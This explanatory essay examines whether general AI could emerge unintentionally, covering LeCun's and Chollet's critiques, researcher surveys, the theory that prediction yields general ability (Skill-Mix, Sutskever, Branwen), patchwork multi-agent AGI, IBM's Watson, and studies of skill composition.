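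LeCun also has a mathematical argument, which appears briefly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper he wrote with three colleagues. If each piece of text has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n pieces contains no error is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces is fully correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 pieces about once in 22,000 times. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Both assumptions look wrong for systems that check their own work. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by working with the company's AI model Claude. A model whose errors accumulated at anything like the formula's rate would have been little help.

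### What LeCun predicts, and what would refute him

People often report LeCun as saying that language models are a dead end. In the 2025 conversation he said he meant a dead end for reaching human-level AI, and that language models would still have a role in turning thoughts into language. He predicts that scaling them up will not be enough. "This is just not going to happen," he said in a May 2025 interview that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he repeated this view at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, telling an audience that this kind of technology was not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

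He is more optimistic about AI in general. In 2025 he thought machines might match people in nearly all domains within a decade, and that merely getting on a good path would take five years at best. In April 2026 he again gave five years as the best case for being on a good path, "but not yet at human intelligence".

The design he favours is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Like a language model, it learns by predicting missing parts of its data, but it predicts an abstract summary of them instead of every detail. Nobody can predict the exact texture of a carpet in a room they haven't seen, and LeCun says networks trained to predict every detail of a video don't learn useful representations. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place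 objects in two laboratories that supplied none of its training data. This is a real result, but picking up objects is far from general intelligence. LeCun also has a stake in the outcome, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models.

LeCun keeps making the same comparisons, though he has not set out one test that would prove him wrong. After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply. He wrote that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, even though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. Readers objected that the 17-year-old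 has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

A fair test of LeCun's view might be whether a system that still works by predicting the next piece of text, with no separate world model, can learn to drive in a few dozen hours or do chores in an unfamiliar house. If one could, LeCun would be wrong, but he might not call it a language model. He said in 2025 that something would reach human-level intelligence but that "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". *From Tokens to States* treats JEPA as the far end of a range that begins with ordinary language models. If that is right, the only disagreement left could be over what to call the machine.

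A strong AI could arise even if LeCun is right about robots and cars, since general intelligence concerns mental tasks. A machine that could prove theorems, run a company and learn new languages would probably qualify, even if it couldn't load a dishwasher. A language model's failure to remember and learn is a more serious objection to calling it general, because the definition includes learning unfamiliar tasks.

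LeCun's missing parts could also come from people who aren't trying to build a strong AI. Meta's researchers joined V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos. A company that adds memory to a chatbot, or lets it control a robot, may only want a better chatbot or robot. LeCun's argument against an accidental strong AI is strong for systems that use only text, but weaker when engineers keep adding other parts to a language model.

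### Chollet on skill and learning

François Chollet's criticism does not depend on bodies or cameras. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which he defined as "skill-acquisition efficiency". A program can become very good at a task because its makers built in the right knowledge or gave it a huge number of examples. That tells us little about how it would manage with a task nobody had prepared it for. In rough outline, and averaged over many tasks, his measure is

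intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar game, one after ten matches and the other after a million, the first is far more intelligent on this measure.

On this view, a language model's many abilities could mislead people. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet, who calls language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and says they work by memorising and interpolating. Interpolating means filling in between examples, as someone might guess the temperature at noon from readings at eleven and one. It works well only near the examples. If language models can only memorise and interpolate, a new combination of them should fail on really new tasks.

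Chollet built the ARC tests to measure this, using puzzles that need little knowledge and that test-takers should not have seen before. Language models' scores on the first version rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, did so well that Chollet wrote in December 2024 that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

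Chollet's more recent position is milder than "curve fit" suggests. In an interview summarised by Summify, he says that scaling language models may be a suboptimal route to AGI and that program synthesis would be more efficient. Program synthesis means searching for a short program that explains a set of examples. Given three pairs of pictures in which the second is always a mirror image of the first, such a system would look for the instruction "reflect", which it could then apply to any picture. Chollet's laboratory is trying to build a new kind of machine learning based on this approach. He attributes much of the success of AI coding agents to the fact that a computer can check their work automatically, for instance by running tests.

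A suboptimal method may be inefficient and still produce strong AI. Results on the third version of the ARC tests suggest that language methods have already come a long way. The puzzles are small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out even the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, written in September 2026 by the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model also turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used them to plan, which is evidence against the claim that descendants of language models can't build a model of a new situation.

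Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed this as a vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), because he had argued for years that AI needed symbolic world models. He doubted that it proved general intelligence, and said the key unknown was how robust the ability was. Kamradt did not claim that Astra was AGI either. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers' reason is that closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the complexity of the real world.

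Astra's result is strong evidence that such systems can learn some new tasks quickly, but weaker evidence that they are as intelligent as people in Chollet's sense. Counting actions measures the experience a player gains inside the game, whereas Chollet's formula also counts everything the player brings to it. Astra was trained on far more text than any person could read. Human players bring a lifetime of experience and whatever evolution built in, and nobody knows how to measure the two kinds of background on the same scale.

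### What most observers think

It is hard to find out whether most observers think an accidental strong AI is unlikely. Two surveys of researchers come closest to addressing the question.

Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 480 people who answered, 327 were in its target group, researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. They were about 5% of everyone who qualified. Only 17% of these researchers agreed that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. They split almost evenly, with 51% agreeing, on whether a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", which is roughly the question Bender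 and Koller had raised two years earlier.

In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, so these answers don't show a general belief that language methods lead nowhere. When asked to guess their colleagues' answers, respondents overestimated support for scaling. They guessed that 47% would agree, nearly three times the true figure.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked more directly about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its presidential panel report, AAAI (2025), drew on a survey of 475 people. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. According to The Decoder, 67% of the respondents came from academia and 53% from North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19% worked in companies.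 Companies build the largest models, so a sample with more of their staff might have answered differently, either because those staff know more about the models or because they have more reason to be hopeful.

The sceptical majority in the AAAI survey rejected a broader claim than LeCun does, because the question covered all current approaches, not only language models. But the question was about scaling, not recombination. Chollet could answer "unlikely" and still expect success from joining neural networks to program synthesis, both of which already exist. The answers also predate the results of 2026, and it seems that no comparable group has been asked the same question since. The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents, but its main questions about human-level AI were about when it would come.

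None of these surveys included a question about whether strong AI might arise by accident, and apparently no other survey has. The AAAI survey's closest question about intentions concerned priorities, and 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. That is an opinion about what researchers should aim for, and it doesn't settle whether they might produce AGI unintentionally.

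Nobody can infer the missing answer from the 76% either. A researcher who thinks current methods are insufficient might expect someone to find the missing piece by luck. Another might think current methods are sufficient and expect a company to use them to build a strong AI deliberately. That researcher would think a strong AI is unlikely to arise without anyone aiming to build it, but for a reason unrelated to what language methods lack.

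## The view that general ability is a by-product of learning to predict text

On this view, predicting text well is so demanding that, past a certain point, a language model can only improve by learning facts, following stories and drawing inferences. The model therefore doesn't need a separate part for reasoning or for knowledge of the world. Engineers who wanted only better text prediction could end up with general ability that none of them designed.

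Training a system for one task often produces other skills. In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) gives the example of a robot hand that researchers trained to solve a Rubik's cube, which also learned dexterous ways of turning objects because it needed them for the cube. Nolfi adds that the more indirectly a skill contributes to the trained task, the less likely a system is to acquire it. It is much less obvious that predicting the next word involves reasoning than that solving a cube involves turning it.

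### How knowledge lowers the loss

The training loss is the average of −log₂ p over a text, where p is the model's probability for the true next piece, so knowledge reduces the loss only by raising p. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, illustrate this with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group. If the text goes on to name the group that feared violence, a model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit at that point. A model that has learned that demonstrations can turn violent, and that councilmen dislike this, gives the councilmen a probability close to 1, so its loss there is close to zero.

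Some of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can know whether a character in a story will order tea or coffee. Arora and Goyal therefore divide it in two:

expected loss = entropy + excess entropy

Entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even if a predictor knew exactly how likely people were to write each word. Excess entropy is the extra loss from predicting less well than that, and it is the only part of the loss that training can reduce.

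This helps explain how a small fall in the loss can go with a large change in ability. A formula that researchers fitted to a family of models called Chinchilla gives

loss ≈ 1.61 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of pieces of training text. The constant 1.61 is an estimate of the entropy. Increasing D from 100 billion to a trillion lowers the last term from about 0.34 to 0.18. That is a modest change in the total, but it removes almost half of the avoidable loss that comes from having too little data. Mistakes like misreading Winograd's pronoun belong to the avoidable part.

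### The culprit's name

The best-known example comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) is a transcript of his conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, the day after GPT-4 came out. Sutskever described a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and starts to announce the culprit's name, which is the next word the model has to predict.

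If there are eight suspects and the model gives each the same probability, its loss on the true name is −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. If it works out the answer and gives the right name a probability of 90%, its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. If it is right about only nine novels in ten, and always divides the remaining 10% of probability evenly among the other seven suspects, its loss is about 6.1 bits for each wrong answer. Its average loss is then about 0.75 bits per novel, which is still more than 2 bits lower than with equal probabilities.

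Even the full 2.85 bits saved by a correct answer comes to less than 0.00003 bits per word in a book of 100,000 words. The model could save about as much by raising the probability it gives to "the" from 50% to 50.02% in each of the roughly 5,000 places where that word comes next.

So training does reward detective work, but weakly, and a model will probably learn many easier things first. The reward is somewhat larger than the gain from predicting one word, because the same skill is useful elsewhere. A model that can tell who is lying will also better predict what the suspects say in chapter six, and the text of court reports and office emails.

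Huang asked how a network could learn to reason in this way. Sutskever answered that reasoning was not a well-defined concept and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go. He thought the main problem at the time was reliability, since the networks already had many of these abilities but could not use them consistently.

### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, that even weak rewards would be enough to produce general ability if networks became large enough. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once engineers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data.

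Branwen describes roughly what a model has learned as its loss falls, measured in bits per character:

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Words, plurals and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Sentences that start to make sense |
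| 1 to 2 | Text that sounds human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Prediction as good as a person's |

Most of the fall in prediction error comes from learning spelling and common phrases. Learning to write "she" rather than "he" after "Janelle" saves one bit in a sentence of about seventy characters, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Avoiding more serious mistakes, such as having a dead character speak ten sentences later, saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because what is left to learn by then is mostly what people would call thinking.

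Branwen had found this argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that anyone could train one. Training might need more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever starting to reason. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* similarly objects that nobody can tell from a claim about perfect prediction when a real model will be close enough, and adds that enthusiasts' main evidence was that GPT-3 was noticeably smarter than GPT-2.

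Using people's average loss as the target is also a problem, because a model could match it by being much better than people at names, quotations and set phrases while being worse at inference. Branwen's argument requires the model to predict as well as a person on every text, which is a much stronger condition.

In 2022 Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the scaling hypothesis was holding up. Sutskever later seemed less sure about scale. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats his remarks as undermining the case that larger language models will reach AGI. Sutskever could still have been right that better prediction requires more understanding, even if scaling turns out to be too slow or expensive a way to gain that understanding.

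### Prediction as compression

Prediction and compression are mathematically the same problem, which gave Sutskever and his colleagues a more general reason to expect useful by-products. If a model gives the next character a probability p, a standard coding method can store that character in about −log₂ p bits. A model with a loss of 2 bits per character could therefore shrink a file that normally uses 8 bits per character to a quarter of its size. To compress a file well, a program has to find patterns in it, and some of those patterns come from the world the text describes.

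An early result at OpenAI encouraged supporters of this view. Researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its artificial neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A reviewer's opinion affects which words come next, so tracking it helps the network predict them.

Arithmetic shows why learning a general rule can work better than memorising. There are a million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. A network could store them all, but the method children learn at school takes only a few steps and covers every one. Branwen suggests that memorising works well early in training, and that networks switch to something like real addition when there are too many examples to store.

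The loss measures only how badly the model predicts the text, not how big the model is, so a big enough network might still do well by memorising. But Arora and Goyal point out that developers often have so much text that the model goes through each passage only once or a few times. By the end of training, its loss on new text is almost as low as on the training text, which memorising particular passages can't explain.

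Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world". He notes that networks trained only on text can learn that red is more like orange than like blue, because information about how things look "slowly leaks in through text". This is a good answer to the claim that text contains only form. Still, learning about the world helps a model compress text only where the world affects what people write.

The argument gives a reason to expect such abilities but does not show how any particular network produces them, so they would be unexplained in the sense used earlier. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, calls this "creation without understanding", though he admits the phrase is somewhat exaggerated because people built these networks on purpose.

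### What language already contains

Prediction works on any data, so this view needs a reason why text should lead to general ability when a record of the weather would not. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) argues that language gives learners abstractions that other people have already worked out. Very few people could invent number words, but children learn them along with the rest of their language. Adults who lack these words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live in a society that counts. A vocabulary contains thousands of such abstractions, which are "much easier to learn than to reinvent".

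If this view is right, training a language model takes much less luck than recombining algorithms at random. Ideas such as number, promise and cause already shape the text, so the model doesn't have to discover them by chance. Robin Hanson made a similar point in 2008 when he argued that a machine would have to inherit much of its content from human culture.

Some neuroscientists have found that the brain's language areas are not active when people do arithmetic or work out what someone else believes, and they infer that language is for communicating thoughts rather than for thinking. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language may help people develop an ability that later works without it. For example, deaf children who grow up without a sign language have difficulty with tasks about other people's beliefs. The dispute matters less for AI than it seems to, because a model could learn abstractions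 from text even if people don't think in words.

Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that networks trained without language could develop the kinds of intelligence animals have but would struggle with analogies and with learning a wide range of skills.

### A theory of combined skills

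General intelligence includes dealing with unfamiliar tasks, so a model would have to combine what it has learned in new ways. Arora and Goyal offer a theory of how learning to predict text could produce this ability. They assume that understanding a passage takes several skills, as if drawn at random from a long list. Winograd's sentence, for instance, requires working out what a pronoun refers to, understanding "because" and knowing something about permits. They also assume that a model's error rate on simple questions about a passage closely tracks its excess entropy.

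The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages, and is reasonably good at most single skills.
2. Making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess entropy, so the new model makes mistakes on about 5% of passages.
3. Now join the passages at random in twos. At most 10% of the joined passages contain a mistake.
4. If each passage needs five skills, each joined passage needs ten, which one can treat as five random pairs. Pairs of skills now take the place that single skills had in step 1, with the same error rate.

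So the larger model should be about as good at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this to sets of four. Since there are far more such sets than passages in the training text, the model must be competent at many sets it has never seen.

This conclusion depends heavily on the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes that passages use random sets of skills, which real passages don't, and it covers only new passages of the same kind as the training text. Step 3 also places two passages side by side, which seems easier than writing one sentence that needs both skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that theories of this type still leave open what the basic skills are and how models combine them in practice.

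### The Skill-Mix test

Arora and others tested this more directly. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, asked models to write a few sentences on a random topic that illustrated a random set of language skills. With a list of 1,000 skills, the number of possible sets of four is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 41 billion

For comparison, Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, contains at most 50 billion sentences. A model that can handle any set it is given can't have seen them all.

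The actual test used 101 skills and 100 topics. In one case, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group) and common-knowledge physics. It wrote as a boastful duellist whose victory was as certain as an object's fall, who was nimble, as most duellists of such renown are, and who could lose only because the ground was uneven. Its first answer was one sentence too long, but it fixed this when asked to check. The researchers took over seven minutes per answer when they tried some sets of four skills themselves.

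GPT-4 also marked the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its marks. These are the percentages of requests for which the best of three attempts got full marks:

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

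In a stricter version of the test, Yu and colleagues removed the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer named it. GPT-4's score fell to 12% for five skills and 8% for six.

They used these lower scores to estimate how often GPT-4 produced something new. They multiplied upper estimates of how common each skill and topic was by the number of sentences in the RedPajama dataset. On average, a given combination of five skills and a topic would appear there at most 0.07 times, so the dataset could contain at most 7% of the possible combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have been new combinations. For six skills, the dataset could contain only about 0.1% of the combinations. For four skills, each combination could appear about five times, so success with four is weak evidence of new combinations when the list has only 101 skills.

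The weak point is that OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. If that data had ten times as much text as RedPajama, the argument would fail for five skills, though it would still hold for six. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. Even so, the result is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just repeating combinations it had seen. It is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because writing a clever sentence about duelling is a small language task.

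Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, found that smaller models could learn to combine skills. They trained two models on about 14,000 short texts written by GPT-4, each showing one to three skills. The training texts used only literary and rhetorical skills, while the test used others, such as logic and physical knowledge. When the models had to combine three skills, the success rate of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat rose from 4% to 37% and that of Mistral-7B from 8% to 49%. The models seem to have learned something about combining skills in general. But the LLaMA model still succeeded only 2% of the time with five skills, and the gains were not accidental, because the researchers deliberately trained the models to combine skills.

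Researchers still use Skill-Mix, partly to find gaps in small models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter Llama model had trouble illustrating modus ponens, the simple argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q".

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) tests more recent large models differently, comparing how well they use a skill by itself and within a long task that mixes several. Accuracy was between 4% and 10% lower on the mixed tasks for all eight leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Planning accuracy fell the most, and the largest models lost only a few points. Combining skills is still harder for these models than using one at a time, though some of the drop may come from the length of the tasks and not from the mixing. The difficulty shrinks as models improve, as Arora and Goyal would expect.

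### Shortcuts

A model can predict well by using a shortcut. Suppose it has learned that the culprit in detective novels is often the most helpful character, and on that basis gives the right name a probability of 50%. This reduces its loss on the name from 3 bits to 1. Following the clues would reduce the loss by 2.85 bits in total, so a model that already uses the shortcut gains only another 0.85 bits by learning to follow them.

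Branwen accepts that networks are "lazy" and learn superficial patterns first, but argues that shortcuts eventually stop helping, and that with enough varied text the only way to improve further is to learn the real structure. Some evidence supports this. Nolfi describes tests in which a story mentions an open chest with only an old key in it, and someone takes the key. Models can predict that the next sentence won't have anyone taking an apple out of the chest. The story never mentions that the chest is now empty, so the model has to keep track of its contents.

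The reply is convincing for things that come up constantly, such as containers and pronouns. It is weaker for rare and difficult inferences, because the training text may not contain enough examples to make a shortcut fail. A model trained only to predict text might therefore be very good at ordinary reasoning but unreliable when a problem requires an unusual inference.

### Whether text limits a model to its writers' abilities

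Nolfi suspects that a model trained only on human text can acquire only the abilities of the people who wrote it, because those are the abilities needed to understand it. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found strategies that no one had known.

This limit would not rule out strong AI, which doesn't have to do anything people can't. Nolfi also thinks a model could surpass any one person by combining what many people know. In one experiment, researchers trained a single network to imitate expert programs that each played a different Atari game, and on some games it did better than the program it had copied.

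A model trained to predict text may not be limited to the ability of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who record cases of a new disease that none of them understands. A doctor only has to write down that a patient who farms bats came in with a cough and later got a fever. To predict the fever from the earlier notes, a model has to learn something about the disease that the doctor didn't know. Predicting the culprit in a detective novel can also be harder than writing it, since the author chose the culprit and never had to work out who it was.

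But text leaves out much of how people achieve things. A published proof usually omits the months of failed attempts behind it, so a model trained only on finished proofs gets little practice in recovering from a bad idea.

### Adding rewards for success

Reinforcement learning can supply that practice, and because it rewards whatever works, it isn't limited to what people already know. AlphaZero learned this way. But reinforcement learning is not a language method. OpenAI used it to train a program to play the video game Dota 2, and Sutskever says this work later developed into the human-feedback training that helped turn its GPT models into ChatGPT. If general ability depends on such training, it isn't a by-product of predicting text alone.

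Defenders of the prediction view can answer that a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 10,000 tries will give it about ten successes to learn from. Learning to predict text may be what gets a model to that point. In 2023 Sutskever went further and said that the second stage of training taught the network no new knowledge, only what people wanted from it. That seems to understate what the second stage does for later models, which can practise on mathematics and computer code until they get the right answer, and probably learn new methods in the process.

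Developers now train models with both prediction and rewards, so the newest models' achievements don't show how far prediction alone would have gone. These models are still recombinations in a broad sense, since both methods are older than the systems that combine them. If a company added rewards only to sell a better programming assistant, and the model also got better at planning and at learning unfamiliar tasks, those gains would be a side effect of two narrow aims, predicting text and programming, instead of one.

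## The view that general ability can come from joining many limited programs

General ability could arise as a side effect of training one model on text, but it could also arise if engineers kept joining programs that each do one limited job until, together, the programs could do most of what people can. The second possibility is the most literal reading of the question, because the engineers would be connecting finished programs instead of training a new one.

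Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known case for the underlying idea in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He described a mind as many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one process chooses where to start, another adds blocks and another checks whether the tower is high enough. The process that adds blocks relies on others to find a block, pick it up and put it on top. The lowest-level processes perform only steps that a simple machine could do.

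If Minsky was right, limited parts are enough to make a mind, but an engineer couldn't tell from this alone which parts to build or how to connect them.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to the AI industry in 2019. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), he argued that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each limited to its own task, than from one unified agent. In Drexler's model, some services develop new ones, which is how the collection would handle a task that none of its existing members could do.

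### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in which a network of agents becomes generally intelligent before any single agent does. Their starting point is that AI skills are uneven. A model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents with different gaps can compensate for one another's weaknesses.

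Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model of firms made up of people and AI, show how large the gain could be. Suppose a job needs both coding and writing, and a team's competence depends on its members' average skill at each:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A specialist who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of only 1.8, and so does one with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 for both skills, so its competence is 5, although no member has improved at either skill. The formula is an assumption, which the economists chose so that one weak skill holds back the whole job. It leaves out the cost of working together, which they model separately.

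In a patchwork, agents would delegate. An agent that receives a task could pass it to whichever agent has the best skills or tools for it. If no agent could do the whole task, they could break it into smaller ones or work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
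3. Agent D, which can run computer code, analyses the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the four could have produced the report alone.

Agents can only delegate if they can find and understand each other, so shared communication protocols are important to the hypothesis. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, for example, are standard formats that let an agent discover and use tools or other agents. The network will stay sparse if connecting an agent remains difficult, but it could grow very quickly if connecting one becomes almost effortless.

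On this view, a general intelligence could arise without anyone wanting one. The most powerful models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to buy cheaper specialized models, and other businesses have a reason to sell programs that select a model for each task.

The change could be gradual, as the network gains one skill after another, or it could be sudden. Suppose the agents in a network can together do 90% of office tasks, but the orchestrator, the program that coordinates them, finds the right agents only half the time, so the network completes 45% of tasks. If someone installs a better orchestrator that finds the right agents 90% of the time, the figure jumps to 81% without any improvement in the agents. Tomašev and colleagues add that an automated process might install the new orchestrator, and that a patchwork might not need a central one, since agents could borrow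 or buy skills from each other directly. They also allow for a weaker kind of patchwork in which people do some narrow jobs for the network while the agents set the goals.

This view draws on a comparison with human organisations. A research institute can solve problems that no member of its staff could solve alone, and a market combines what thousands of traders know. But the members of an institute already have general intelligence. When a procedure doesn't fit a case, they notice and improvise. Institutes are therefore good evidence that generally intelligent people can achieve more together, but much weaker evidence that joining limited programs would produce general ability.

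### Watson

IBM's Watson is a good test because its builders deliberately tried to build one impressive ability from many limited language programs. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, writes that the team assumed from the start that no single algorithm would solve question answering and that they would have to combine many that analysed the text in different ways.

IBM's first attempt to build a system for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by combining published methods failed, though the team were experts with a clear target. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that IBM already had a question-answering system, which four people had been developing for six years. After a month of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13% of the clues right. The team then spent many months programming algorithms from the research literature and adding them to the usual chain of modules,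 with no significant effect. They found few examples of published methods that people had successfully moved from one system to another.

By the end of 2007 they had switched to a new design called DeepQA, which eventually used more than 100 techniques. It processed each clue in five stages.

1. Several programs analysed the clue in parallel, looking at its grammar, the names in it and the type of answer it asked for.
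2. Search programs went through encyclopedias, news stories and other texts and extracted several hundred candidate answers.
3. Some quick tests reduced these to about 100.
4. The system searched for more evidence about each remaining candidate, and over 50 scoring programs rated that evidence.
5. A final program merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then ranked them and estimated the probability that the best one was right. Watson pressed the buzzer only if that probability was high enough.

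One clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and one of the passages Watson found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Scorers that matched words scored Ford and Nixon about equally, because both names are in the sentence. A scorer that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher, because he was the one pardoned.

The system learned how much weight to give each score by training on old questions with known answers. This made new techniques easy to add, because their developers didn't need to know how the other hundred worked. A new program only had to produce a score, and training would give that score little weight if it was useless. In the earlier chain of modules, by contrast, each module passed its mistakes on to the next.

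Watson's results improved quickly at first, then more slowly. At the end of 2008, it was right on about 70% of the clues it answered when it attempted only the 70% it was most confident about. By 2010 it was right on about 85% at the same share of clues, and in January 2011 it beat two human champions. Ferrucci recalls that each improvement was smaller than the last because only the hardest problems remained. The team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, each using about 2,000 hours of processor time on average.

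Watson's successful design also explains why it remained a question-answering system. Its search programs produced possible answers, its scorers rated them and its final program chose one. No rearrangement of these parts could have planned a journey or learned chess, because none of them produced a plan or a move. Watson's developers ran experiments and kept the changes that improved its answers, so more experiments made it better at answering questions.

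The DeepQA team moved the system to a different set of questions, from a competition run by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In 2008 an unmodified DeepQA got about 35% of these right. After engineers spent a few weeks adding components from two older systems and training the final ranking on TREC questions, it got over 60%. The older systems, which were built for TREC, each got less than 50%. This is evidence for the view, since the combined system beat both older ones at the task they were built for. However, people identified the missing components and supplied questions with known answers, and a general intelligence would have to do most of that adapting itself.

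### When working skills fail together

A defender of the view could say that Watson is out of date, because a language model can do a wider range of jobs than a *Jeopardy!* scorer. One might naturally expect that such a model could learn a set of separate skills and combine them as needed. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this expectation on small models.

The researchers froze each model's parameters and taught it new skills with "soft prompts", which are learned blocks of numbers placed in front of the input. Each block was the size of 20 invented words. One block made the model move every digit of a string one place to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another made it swap neighbouring digits, which would turn that result into 66747328. The researchers taught four models six such digit skills, and taught three models six skills for editing the name or the total in a short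 record.

Almost all the skills worked well alone. The researchers then tested pairs of skills in two ways. In the one-call test, the model received both blocks together and had to give the final result directly. In the two-call test, it wrote out the result of the first skill, which became the input for the second. The table gives the range of average accuracy across the models.

| Task | One call | Two calls |
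|---|---|---|
| Changing digits | 0.9% to 6.4% | 88.2% to 100% |
| Editing records | 1.1% to 7.6% | 99.0% to 100% |

The 88.2% is low mainly because one skill had failed to train properly, and without that batch of skills it rises to 98.1%.

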